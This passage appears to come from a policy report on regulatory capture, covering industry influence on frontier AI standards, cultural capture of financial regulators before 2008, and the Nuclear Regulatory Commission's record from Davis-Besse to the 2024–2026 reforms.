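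The choice matters beyond the two companies. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week after Pachocki's post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits, with safeguards before each further step. Altman also said that discussing perplexity could advance the White House accord, under which companies promised to develop standards. If the government made the accord binding, a measure that began in an OpenAI blog post could end up in federal law.

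### Telling expertise from self-interest

Companies have a strong claim to help draft the standards. They are often the first to see a new hazard, as Boeing was with MCAS. An outsider might also write a rule that nobody can follow, such as one requiring proof that a model will never help with a weapon. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, particularly because it gives regulators technical knowledge. In the perplexity dispute, Anthropic had the data to test OpenAI's idea and did so within two weeks.

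That example also suggests a safeguard, since a rival with different interests can expose a flaw that officials would miss. But rivals are unlikely to object to a weakness that benefits them all, such as a shorter testing period that would save every developer money. Officials would need critics from outside the industry to challenge those weaknesses, and would have to pay some of them to take part.

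Good records would make self-serving drafting easier to detect. If an authority published each draft alongside the comments and meetings that led to changes, an investigator could see whether companies won changes without offering evidence. Officials could also check claims that a rule was unworkable. If a developer said that a test would take six months and then ran it in three weeks for a large customer, officials would have reason to distrust its next estimate.

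The most direct check is to apply competing measures to the same models. Suppose outside testers examine twenty models and find six dangerous. A developer's preferred measure identifies four of the six but misses the two the developer made. A university's measure identifies five, including both of the developer's. The developer might still have a good argument for its own measure, such as fewer false alarms or a much lower cost. If it had none but still lobbied officials to reject the university's measure, the authority would have strong evidence that the developer was protecting its own models.

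## Shared outlook: financial regulators before 2008

Officials may favour an industry because they have come to see the world much as it does, even when nobody has offered them anything and they have all the evidence they need. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) called this cultural capture. It works through assumptions that regulators and companies share but rarely state, and it can lead to the same favourable rules as a bribe. Kwak used the idea to help explain why American bank regulators granted much of what banks asked for in the two decades before the 2007–2009 crisis.

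### How an outlook spreads

Kwak describes three channels of influence: group identity, status and relationships.

People tend to trust members of their own group, even when they were assigned to it by chance. In one experiment, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of other platoons. Bank regulators and bankers often moved into each other's jobs, so an examiner could easily imagine being a banker. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. When one of its executives mistook an employee of its existing regulator for a visitor and introduced himself, the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

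People also defer to those with high status, even when the status is irrelevant. Experimenters once labelled some players "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but really almost at random, and other players then offered the stars more money. Wall Street had wealth, glamour and the support of Nobel-winning economists. At one point 40% of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work went into finance. Simon Johnson (2009), a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, argued in *The Quiet Coup* that the industry had gained political power through "a kind of cultural capital—a belief system". *Pierre Bourdieu, Tim Geithner, and Cultural Capital* (2009), published on The Baseline Scenario, the blog Johnson ran with Kwak, compared this to learning how to talk about Rembrandt, which marks a person as belonging to a certain class. An official could similarly show sophistication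 by talking about financial innovation as bankers did.

Relationships matter because people care what their regular contacts think of them. Supermarket cashiers worked faster when productive colleagues behind them could see them, but only if their shifts often overlapped. Financial regulators saw bankers far more often than they saw bank customers. Even after the crisis, the head of the American derivatives regulator estimated that over 90% of 475 recent meetings were with large institutions and corporations.

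In his 2008 paper *Central Banks and Financial Crises*, Willem Buiter, a former Bank of England policymaker, described cognitive regulatory capture, in which officials absorb an industry's aims and "perception of reality" as if by osmosis. He accused the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, of listening to Wall Street and believing what it heard.

Suppose four examiners each let a bank hold less capital against losses. Anna has taken the bank's money. Ben hopes to work there. Carla has believed since university that markets judge risk better than officials do, and would have approved the same request from a bank she had never heard of. David had no firm view, and the bank's arguments persuaded him largely because they came from impressive people who had attended his business school and worked down the corridor from him. Only David's decision is a clear case of cultural capture.

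Anna and Ben might change sides for a better offer, but David would not, because he believes he is serving the public. These motives can combine. Kwak suggests that an official who might later want a job at a bank will be more comfortable if she believes that free markets help ordinary people.

The experiments show that identity, status and relationships can affect behaviour, but not that these factors changed any regulator's decision. Kwak thinks such an effect will be impossible to prove in most cases. He also accepts that cultural capture may lack the intent that Carpenter and Moss's definition requires.

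### Letting banks measure their own risk

Bank capital is the money that a bank's owners lose before its depositors and other lenders lose anything. The Basel I agreement of 1988 required banks to hold at least

capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

The risk weight was 100% for business loans and 50% for most mortgages, so a bank needed $4 million of capital for $100 million of mortgages. These weights were crude, since mortgages are not all half as risky as business loans. Under Basel II, which supervisors from the leading economies agreed in 2004, large banks could estimate risk with their own models. If a bank's model implied a weight of 15%, the bank would need only $1.2 million for the same mortgages, and could lend more than three times as much with the same capital.

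Kwak argues that status helped such models win acceptance. Regulators who could not follow the mathematics had to choose between a rule everyone knew was wrong and a new theory that famous economists supported. Deferring to the economists may have been reasonable, but it also let officials feel they were at the forefront of finance.

Ordinary lobbying may explain as much as a shared outlook does. *I just cannot get you out of my head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014) cites research that found that the financial lobby had made Basel II much weaker than its predecessor, to the benefit of large institutions. Basel II cannot explain the American failures, because the large American banks had not yet adopted it when the crisis began.

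In 2004 the SEC took the same approach on Wall Street when it began to let the largest investment banks calculate their capital with internal models, which gave them more freedom to borrow. In return, the SEC gained the power to supervise the banks' parent companies, but according to Kwak it hardly used it. Two of the banks in the programme collapsed in 2008. JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns with the Federal Reserve's help, and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt.

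This case is weaker evidence of cultural capture than it first appears. The programme was voluntary, and no law let the SEC impose such supervision on the parent companies, so officials may have offered easier capital rules to gain powers they lacked. It is also unclear whether the new rules caused the banks' heavy borrowing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that several of the banks had borrowed more relative to their capital in 1998 than in 2006. The SEC's failure to use its new powers is harder to excuse. It could reflect too much trust in the banks, or a shortage of staff or skill.

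### Washington Mutual, Countrywide and the choice of regulator

An American bank can choose its main regulator by choosing its charter, the licence under which it operates. Supporters say the resulting competition between regulators protects banks from unreasonable officials and discourages needless rules. Critics expect regulators to attract banks by being lenient.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) regulated savings banks known as thrifts and depended on the fees they paid. Its largest thrift, Washington Mutual, supplied as much as 15% of its fee income. In 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, converted to a thrift and so came under the OTS. According to the official inquiry into the crisis, cited in *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), Countrywide switched because its previous regulators had been examining its property appraisals more closely and had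 criticised mortgages that let borrowers choose how much to pay each month.

Washington Mutual, which had about $300 billion in assets, failed in September 2008. It was the largest bank failure in American history, and it would have used up the entire fund that insures bank deposits if JPMorgan Chase had not agreed to take the bank over. Congressional investigators blamed the failure largely on delayed action, which they attributed to inconsistent oversight by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund. At another thrift, IndyMac, the OTS allowed managers to backdate new capital to make the company appear stronger than it was.

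Self-interest explains these events better than culture does. An agency that loses fees when a company leaves has a reason to be lenient, even if its officials dislike bankers. A shared outlook may still have made leniency easier to justify, but Kwak himself says the agency acted as it did because it was pursuing fee-paying "customers". Backdating capital is also hard to explain by a sincere belief in free markets, since free markets depend on honest accounts.

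### The New York Fed

The best evidence of a shared outlook comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what had gone wrong, as Beim (2014) later told a Senate committee. The fullest account of Beim's 27-page report is a ProPublica investigation, reprinted in Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014) and PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). Beim found that examiners feared contradicting their superiors and that layers of review weakened their findings. Several people told him that supervisors showed banks "excessive deference". One said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove this remark, but he refused.

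Examiners who worked inside the banks relied on good relations to get information. According to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*, the report found that they often thought a non-confrontational style would help. This resembles Kwak's relationship channel, although an examiner might also stay friendly because people tell her more. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) quotes the report as saying that some of Beim's interviewees thought the supervisors deferred to banks because they lacked seniority, training, experience and confidence. Better training might fix that problem, but it would help much less with a supervisor who had come to identify with bankers.

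Carmen Segarra, an examiner who joined the New York Fed in 2011 and worked on Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. She had concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She later said that her superiors pressed her to change this finding and dismissed her when she refused, which the New York Fed disputed. *Here's an Idea*, by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that the recordings show managers who had lost track of their priorities. The recordings were made after the crisis, so they can't establish what supervisors thought before 2008, but they do suggest that the deference Beim described persisted after his report.

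The New York Fed's structure is another possible explanation for its leniency. Demos' *Regulatory Capture* points out that the regional Federal Reserve banks are not government agencies, and that banks choose a majority of each one's board. An institution that answers partly to banks might be lenient even if its examiners had nothing in common with bankers.

Buiter's main example is the Federal Reserve's emergency offer in March 2008 to lend securities dealers up to $200 billion of government bonds in exchange for riskier assets. The bank that valued those assets acted as the dealer's agent. Buiter called the arrangement "far too cosy", because the dealer and its agent could agree on too high a price and leave the Federal Reserve with bad collateral. The design did favour Wall Street, but officials were also trying to stop a panic and had little time to build something better. Alan Blinder,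 a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, defended it at the conference where Buiter spoke. The Atlanta Fed's *Deep questions from Jackson Hole* (2008) called his defence as forthright as Buiter's attack.

### Britain's light touch

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised banks lightly before the crisis. Adair Turner, who became its chair in 2008, later used the term "cognitive capture" for financial regulators' tendency to solve problems together with a bank when they should have been enforcing the rules. According to the Dutch central bank's *Biases in supervision* (2015), *The Turner Review*, his 2009 report on the crisis, described a widespread belief that new techniques had made a larger and more complex financial system safe.

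British politicians shared this belief and applied pressure of their own. In 2005 the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained that respectable companies saw the FSA as a serious obstacle to doing business. The economist John Kay, quoted in openDemocracy's *Bourdieu & the crisis*, called investment bankers the country's most powerful political lobby and saw no political support for action against them. An FSA supervisor who doubted a bank's model therefore had good reason to keep quiet, whatever she thought of bankers. Researchers would need records of what supervisors thought at the time to tell whether a supervisor who raised no objection was being cautious or agreed with the bank.

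### Two attempts to measure the problem

Banks choose their regulators, so a regulator may seem lenient only because it supervises different banks. Agarwal and his colleagues avoided this problem by studying state-chartered banks that state and federal examiners inspected in turn, usually every 12 or 18 months. The examiners rated each bank from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. Because the schedule did not depend on the bank's condition, they could compare how the two kinds of examiner treated the same bank between 1996 and 2010.

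Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, and state examiners made 55% of the upgrades. They differed most when rating a bank's management, the rating that leaves the most room for judgement. A bank was 40% more likely to become a problem bank later if federal examiners had rated it more harshly than state examiners by one standard deviation more than usual.

State examiners were about 50% more lenient, relative to federal ones, when local unemployment was one standard deviation higher. They were also more lenient in states that spent less of their supervisory budget on training. Examiners were stricter in states where they more often moved on to jobs in finance, and measures of state corruption explained almost none of the differences between states. A 2012 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* said industry capture could explain some of these differences, but the 2013 version found no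 support for this. State examiners did go easier on larger banks, which pay higher fees but also employ more people and are harder to understand.

A state examiner who fears that closing a bank will cost local jobs may be giving a real public interest too much weight, but she is not captured by the bank. The researchers did not measure how examiners felt about bankers. They also could not detect an outlook that state and federal examiners shared, because if both groups trusted banks too much, their ratings would agree and both would be wrong. The main results cover mostly small banks in good condition, so they provide little evidence about the supervision of Wall Street.

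About half of Dutch financial supervisors come from the industry. Veltrop and de Haan, who both worked at the Dutch central bank, measured outlook directly by surveying 254 supervisors there and at the Dutch markets regulator. They asked respondents whether they agreed with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult", and how their boss would rate their work.

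Supervisors who had worked longer in finance identified with the industry more, but the correlation was only 0.17, so this experience accounted for about 3% of the variation. Those who had worked longer as supervisors also identified with the industry slightly more, as one would expect if contact with banks shapes outlook. The simple correlation between identification with the industry and performance was close to zero, but identification was associated with worse performance after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, including how strongly people identified with being a supervisor. This association disappeared among supervisors with a strong professional identity.

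This is still weak evidence that identification makes supervisors lenient. The study measured performance as doing assigned duties adequately, not as standing up to a bank, and supervisors were in effect rating themselves. Their answers correlated only 0.17 with their formal annual evaluations. A supervisor who felt close to banks might also judge her own work more harshly for some unrelated reason. The study shows that such feelings exist and can be measured, which was an advance, but it did not examine any decisions about banks.

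### Belief, politics, weak powers and hindsight

Many regulators sincerely believed that freer markets made credit cheaper and easier to get, and respected economists agreed. From Ronald Reagan onward, presidents appointed officials who had favoured deregulation long before they met the banks they would oversee. Kwak claims only that cultural capture probably "lent a helping hand" to deregulation, not that it was the sole or primary reason. He recognises that a constant feature of human behaviour cannot by itself explain a change in policy, but he thinks the effect grew stronger as finance became more complex, lobbying increased, and bankers' pay rose further above regulators'.

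Weak legal powers are a better excuse for some agencies than for others. The SEC had little authority over the parents of investment banks, but the Federal Reserve had a 1994 law that covered abusive mortgages from any lender. Yet for years it declined to examine the mortgage lenders that banks owned through separate subsidiaries, which Kwak thinks contradicted the law's intent.

Hindsight makes all these decisions look worse, since nobody knew in 2004 that house prices would collapse, but some people objected at the time. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed to free them from more state laws. It received more than 2,700 comments, and the vast majority of those that were not form letters opposed the plan. The agency adopted the core of the plan anyway. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned the Federal Reserve's main policy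 conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. A vice-chair of the Federal Reserve and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised him, and policy did not change.

These warnings show that regulators had heard the opposing view, but not why they rejected it. A regulator who considered Rajan's argument on its merits and found it weak was mistaken rather than captured. Kwak's explanation fits better if she dismissed the argument because nobody she admired took it seriously, though her public statement might be the same in either case.

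### Telling capture from agreement

Officials should judge a claim on the evidence, so the clearest sign of cultural capture would be a judgement that depends on who makes the claim. Suppose 200 examiners review the same memo, which recommends lower capital requirements and contains one serious error. Half believe a famous bank wrote it, and half believe a little-known consumer group did. If 50 examiners in the consumer group half catch the error but only 30 in the bank half do, the bank's status has probably weakened their scrutiny. Examiners might reasonably trust a bank's expertise, but that wouldn't justify missing a serious error, which is why the memo includes one.

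Kwak doubts that experiments can isolate such motives in real policymaking, and this one would show a weakness but not whether it had affected any past decision. An agency could get better evidence by randomly assigning examiners to banks and tracking their ratings. If examiners grew more lenient the longer they worked inside a bank, while newcomers rated the same bank more harshly, the examiners' earlier beliefs could not easily explain the change. But the longer-serving examiners might have learned that the bank was safer than it looked, so the agency would also have to check whose ratings better predicted later losses.

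### A shared outlook in AI

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where regulators resemble the people they regulate, know them socially, admire their purpose and status, and must decide technical questions where the benefits are unclear. A frontier AI licensing authority would probably meet all of these conditions. Government testers already include former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, METR's staff have friends at the labs they evaluate, and few subjects now carry more prestige than frontier AI.

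Officials and developers could share either worry or enthusiasm about AI. Some officials, evaluators, funders and lab researchers have spent years in the same circles discussing how AI might cause a catastrophe. Such an official might trust a company that expresses the same fear, and examine its safeguards less closely than a rival's. Other officials share friends and assumptions with technology investors who think delay would let China win. These officials might agree too readily that a test is unnecessary. In both cases, the official would believe she was protecting the public.

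Neither outlook is evidence of capture by itself. Many people worried about dangerous AI before they had any connection to a leading developer, and before some of those developers existed. Others favour speed for reasons unrelated to the companies' profits. The leading developers also disagree in public, so officials hear competing arguments more often than they would if the developers agreed. The bigger risk may be beliefs that all the developers share. If the authority accepted, for example, that only people who have built frontier models can judge them, it would discount outside critics before hearing their arguments.

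There is very little evidence that any of this has affected AI policy. Some experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that officials defer to skill and prestige, but that is opinion, not measurement. No one seems to have asked government AI testers the questions that Veltrop and de Haan asked Dutch supervisors. Even if someone did, surveying a small office could not give a firm answer, because detecting a correlation of 0.17 reliably takes about 270 people.

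In the Dutch results, identification with the industry seemed harmless among people who also identified strongly as supervisors. Bank examination is an old profession with its own training and career path. Government testing of frontier models is only a few years old, so its staff have had little time to develop a similar professional identity.

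## Captured or too cautious: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has had half a century to develop the professional identity that government AI testers lack. Critics still accuse it of being too lenient and too cautious, and both complaints could be true. Environmental groups say it lets old plants run with known problems, while many supporters of nuclear power think its slow, expensive reviews stop companies from building new ones.

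### Promoting and policing nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), to encourage a commercial nuclear industry and also protect the public from that industry's hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that these functions "proved to be incompatible" within a single agency. In 1955, AEC commissioner Willard Libby feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

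A year later, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had reservations, but the AEC granted a construction permit. In 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the reactor's core melted.

The utilities were more hesitant about building reactors than the AEC was, even though the permit looks like a favour to industry. They worried about costs and accidents, so the AEC offered them subsidised research and seven years' free use of government-owned fuel. Officials were eager for reactors largely because they feared losing a "nuclear power race" to the Soviet Union. The AEC favoured the industry because Congress had told it to create one, which is not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. An AI licensing authority with a duty to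 promote American AI could become lenient in the same way, even if no developer lobbied it.

By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to develop it and regulate its safety, according to the NRC's *Our History*. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both. The NRC took over its safety work in January 1975, and a new energy research agency took over development. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, argues that the law that made this split probably did more than any other to slow nuclear power. But electricity demand was also growing more slowly by then, and high interest rates made reactors expensive to finance.

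The industry now pays for most of its own regulation. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) says that the agency must recover about 100% of its budget through fees, apart from certain excluded costs. In 2026 this comes to $818.8 million of its $971.5 million budget, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*. Each operating reactor owes an annual fee of about $5.6 million, and applicants also pay for reviews by the hour. These fees give companies less leverage than thrifts had over the Office of Thrift Supervision, because a reactor's owner cannot switch regulators.

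### The delayed shutdown at Davis-Besse

Critics who consider the NRC captured often cite Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio owned by FirstEnergy. In 2001, after cracks appeared at another plant, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. They had to do this by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required shutting down the reactor, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it stopped for refuelling at the end of March.

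GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, says that all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles. By mid-September, NRC staff had concluded that Davis-Besse failed to meet four of five safety principles, and in November they drafted an order to shut it down. The agency then asked FirstEnergy whether it could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The company offered to shut down by 16 February, lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke.

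The NRC accepted, though one of its officials considered the measures "window dressing". The agency later learned that the operator would have other duties.

In March 2002 FirstEnergy found a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor's lid. Leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the coolant. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

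The NRC had estimated the added risk of core damage by multiplying the yearly chance that a nozzle would break and release coolant by the chance that the lost coolant would lead to core damage:

1/50 × 1/370 ≈ 1/18,500 per year

GAO's consultants thought the risk estimate was too low because it ignored corrosion. It also left out the large uncertainty in both numbers. Even so, the estimate was above the level of risk the Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally accepted.

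The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the agency seemed to require absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. GAO called this a Catch-22, because inspectors could get that proof only by shutting the plant down.

The commissioners rejected most of these findings. Their chairman replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003) that the agency had always allowed later inspections if a company could justify them, and that its experts had unanimously found no significant safety concern about the nozzles. The cracks turned out to be within the range the experts had predicted, and the staff who made the decision had not known about the corrosion.

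This is a good defence of the staff's judgement about the cracks but a poor one of the agency's wider oversight. In 2000 an NRC inspector at the plant saw evidence of rust and boric acid on the lid without recognising its importance. The inspector general, Bell (2004), reports in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that NRC management later acknowledged an "institutional failure" during the 2000 refuelling stop.

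GAO found no evidence in the NRC's records to support or refute the financial motive, and the agency had not documented the meeting where it made the decision. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information to justify the delay, and it agreed to pay $28 million. As with Boeing's MCAS software, the company's concealment may explain the regulator's decision as much as capture does.

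### Licence renewals and the rules after Fukushima

A reactor's first licence lasts 40 years, and the NRC can extend it by 20 years at a time. Nearly all American reactors have received one extension, and 25 had received a second by June 2026, according to the Department of Energy.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's License Renewal Program* (2007) examined how carefully the agency reviewed applications to renew reactor licenses. The auditors took 458 passages from NRC reports about plants' operating experience, such as past equipment problems and repairs. About 76% contained no substantive comment from the NRC. Some repeated the company's application almost word for word, so a reader could mistake the company's conclusions for the agency's. NRC reviewers also said they generally did not search companies' repair databases themselves.

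The inspector general still considered the overall process comprehensive, and accepted that staff might have done independent work without describing it. The audit shows that outsiders could not tell how well the NRC had checked many of the applications, but it does not show that the NRC renewed the licence of an unsafe plant.

Renewal reviews also leave out parts such as motors and batteries, because the NRC assumes routine maintenance will reveal their ageing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plants and Nuclear Excuses* challenges this assumption by quoting a finding that more than two-thirds of certain equipment problems involved parts left in service well beyond their expected life.

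The Fukushima accident in March 2011 led to a dispute within the agency. A year later, the NRC ordered American plants to obtain portable pumps and generators, among other changes. Its staff also recommended filters for the emergency vents on reactors similar to Fukushima's, to trap radioactive material if operators had to release pressure. The staff accepted that the measurable benefits did not justify the cost, but thought the filters worthwhile once they counted other benefits. The industry opposed the filters, and in 2015 the commissioners ended work on a rule that could have required them.

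In 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to weaken another proposed rule. The staff's version would have required plants to protect their emergency equipment against the flood and earthquake hazards recalculated for each site. The majority preferred to deal with those hazards plant by plant. The industry benefited from both decisions, but the commissioners could defend them on cost grounds, and the 2012 orders had already imposed substantial new requirements.

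### Slow reviews and few new reactors

In *Executive Order 14300* (2025), President Trump made the opposite complaint, blaming an overly cautious NRC for how few new reactors the country has built. He counted 133 completed reactors that the government had authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two authorised since then that had entered commercial operation.

The NRC's reviews have been slow. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build two reactors in March 2008 and received their licence almost four years later. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million to get its first design through the process. The inspector general's 2007 audit found that even a licence renewal typically took the NRC 22 months, after a company had spent about two years and $20 million preparing its application. Too much caution can also lead to deaths, because a coal plant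 may run and pollute for longer while a safe reactor waits for approval.

In his order, Trump also accused the NRC of drawing out reviews to collect more hourly fees. The fee system gives it little reason to do so. Congress sets the agency's budget, and the law fixes the share that fees must cover. A slow review hurts the applicant, but any extra hourly fees reduce what the NRC collects in annual fees, so its total revenue doesn't rise.

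Economics explains much of the shortage of new reactors. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors at eight sites, but utilities completed only the two at Vogtle. Those two cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, and began operating about seven years late. In South Carolina, utilities abandoned two licensed reactors in 2017 after spending $9 billion. A group of western towns cancelled the first NuScale plant in 2023 when its expected price rose. By then the NRC had approved an earlier NuScale design, but not the more powerful version planned for that plant. Cheap natural gas made all these projects harder to justify.

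These failures do not clear the NRC entirely. Safety rules affect the cost of building a reactor, and Vogtle's builders needed the agency's consent for many design changes during construction. The licensing process may also have discouraged other companies from applying. But if slow licensing were the main obstacle, utilities would have built more of the reactors the NRC had approved.

### Inspection by the industry

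A private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), also inspects American reactors. Nuclear utilities founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island melted about half of a reactor's core. About every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced staff from other companies examines each plant. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and reports to the company's chief executive.

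Utilities accept this scrutiny because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. They also want good ratings because chief executives learn one another's results at a private annual meeting, and the industry's insurer charges more for badly rated plants.

INPO keeps its ratings and reports from the public, which probably makes plant staff more willing to discuss mistakes but also lets problems last. INPO had privately criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut it down in 1987, after operators were found asleep on duty. In early 1988 INPO sent the owner's board a severe report, and the company's president resigned. The public could have pressed for changes much earlier if it had known about INPO's criticism.

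The NRC can read INPO's reports, but outsiders usually cannot. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold a set of them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. The public therefore cannot judge whether INPO is strict or whether the NRC relies on it too much. INPO's visits did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

Like nuclear utilities, AI developers fear that one company's disaster could damage the whole industry. But most utilities were regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could show one another their mistakes without losing customers. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did the same, they would be giving useful information to direct competitors.

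### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress tried to speed up the NRC in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which passed with large majorities from both parties. The act required the agency to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. It also required lower fees for companies seeking to license advanced reactors (Nuclear News, *NRC cuts fees by 50 percent for advanced reactor applicants*, 2025). In 2026, these companies pay $154 an hour for certain work instead of the full rate of $337 (American Nuclear Society, *NRC news*).

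Trump's *Executive Order 14300* of May 2025 went further, giving the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing reactor may keep running. The order also required the agency to cut staff and rewrite its rules. The following month Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without giving a public reason, which raised doubts about the agency's independence from the president. The NRC's current chairman, Ho Nieh, insists that "independence does not mean isolation" and thinks rising demand for power requires faster licensing (Acharya, 2026).

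The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has sped up its reviews. It reported that in 2025 it finished its technical review of TerraPower's construction permit application within 18 months, approved a second NuScale design and renewed 13 licences. In April 2026 it renewed the licence of the Robinson plant in South Carolina, which the NRC (2026) called its fastest renewal ever. The faster approvals may mean that earlier reviews wasted time or that the agency now checks less, and speed alone is not enough to tell which.

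The order required the NRC to propose its rewritten rules by 23 February 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), but the agency was still announcing major proposals months later. Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) described a 553-page proposal in July, and another followed in September. The NRC completed its first major reactor rule under the order in October, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The rule lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors, but they must still show that their own designs meet the NRC's requirements.

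Other changes affect safety more directly. In July the NRC proposed to drop the requirement that plants keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable and rely on defined thresholds instead. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators supported efficient regulation but questioned whether the NRC had studied the combined effect of its 27 planned rule changes. They also asked for records of staff objections, which could help show whether managers had overruled their experts.

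In November the NRC limited the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel the AEC had overridden in the 1950s. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that the committee will concentrate on new designs and important safety issues. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reported that it would no longer have to review licence renewals. *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors* (Patteson, 2026) reported that Democrats had already objected in July to a bill that would limit the committee's reviews. The committee's chairman supports the November rule. Still, if NRC staff copied a company's claims into a renewal report, as the 2007 audit found, one fewer group of experts would be likely to notice.

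### Applying the test for capture

Carpenter and Moss's three requirements give a different result for each complaint.

| Complaint | Specific public interest | Shift toward the industry | Industry action that caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | Timely inspection, or a sound reason to wait | Likely: the NRC dropped a drafted shutdown order | Partly shown: FirstEnergy sought the delay and gave false information |
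| Licence renewals | Independent checks on ageing plants | Not shown: weak reports may conceal adequate checks | Not shown |
| Rules after Fukushima | Protection against extreme accidents | Arguable: commissioners rejected stricter staff proposals | Uncertain: the industry objected, but commissioners had their own reasons |
| Slow reviews of new reactors | Safe reactors without needless delay | Not shown: delay hurts applicants, but could help existing plants | Not shown |

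Davis-Besse comes closest to capture, but it was one bad decision, and capture has to be repeated. The decisions after Fukushima might be part of a pattern, since the commissioners again gave great weight to companies' costs. Showing capture would require evidence that the industry had caused the agency to value those costs more than the public interest justified. The changes since 2025 are even harder to attribute to companies, because the president ordered many of them.

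Approval rates would not resolve the dispute. Suppose the owners of 100 old reactors want new licences, and 20 of the reactors are unsafe. If a competent agency has a clear standard, the owners of the unsafe reactors might not apply, and the agency approves the other 80. A captured agency receives all 100 applications and approves them all. An overly cautious agency demands such expensive evidence that only the owners of 40 safe reactors apply, and it approves those 40. All three agencies approve 100% of the applications they receive.

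Inspecting a sample of approved reactors would reveal capture but not excess caution. To detect excess caution, researchers would have to find safe projects that companies had abandoned because of the review. They would also need to rule out high construction costs and weak demand as causes, since these ended many projects the NRC had already licensed.

### Old plants and new entrants

An agency could be too lenient with old reactors and too strict with new ones. The owner of an old plant wants quick renewals, low annual fees and few expensive upgrades. A start-up wants the NRC to spend time understanding an unfamiliar design and to change rules written for older technology. If the agency has a fixed number of engineers, more work for one group can mean longer waits for the other.

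The two groups also have different interests in fees. If annual fees on existing plants had to cover the start-ups' discount, the plants' owners would be subsidising possible competitors. Congress reduced this conflict by excluding some costs from those the NRC must recover through fees, including $19.6 million to support the discount, according to the NRC.

Being lenient with old plants and strict with new ones would suit an established utility that wanted to avoid competition, but it could also happen because officials know the old designs well and have little experience with new ones. The industry's main trade association supported the ADVANCE Act, which is evidence against a general campaign to keep newcomers out. Many utilities may want to build new reactors themselves. The NRC's September proposal, as summarised by Newsroom America, also offered more flexibility to existing plants and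 new applicants.

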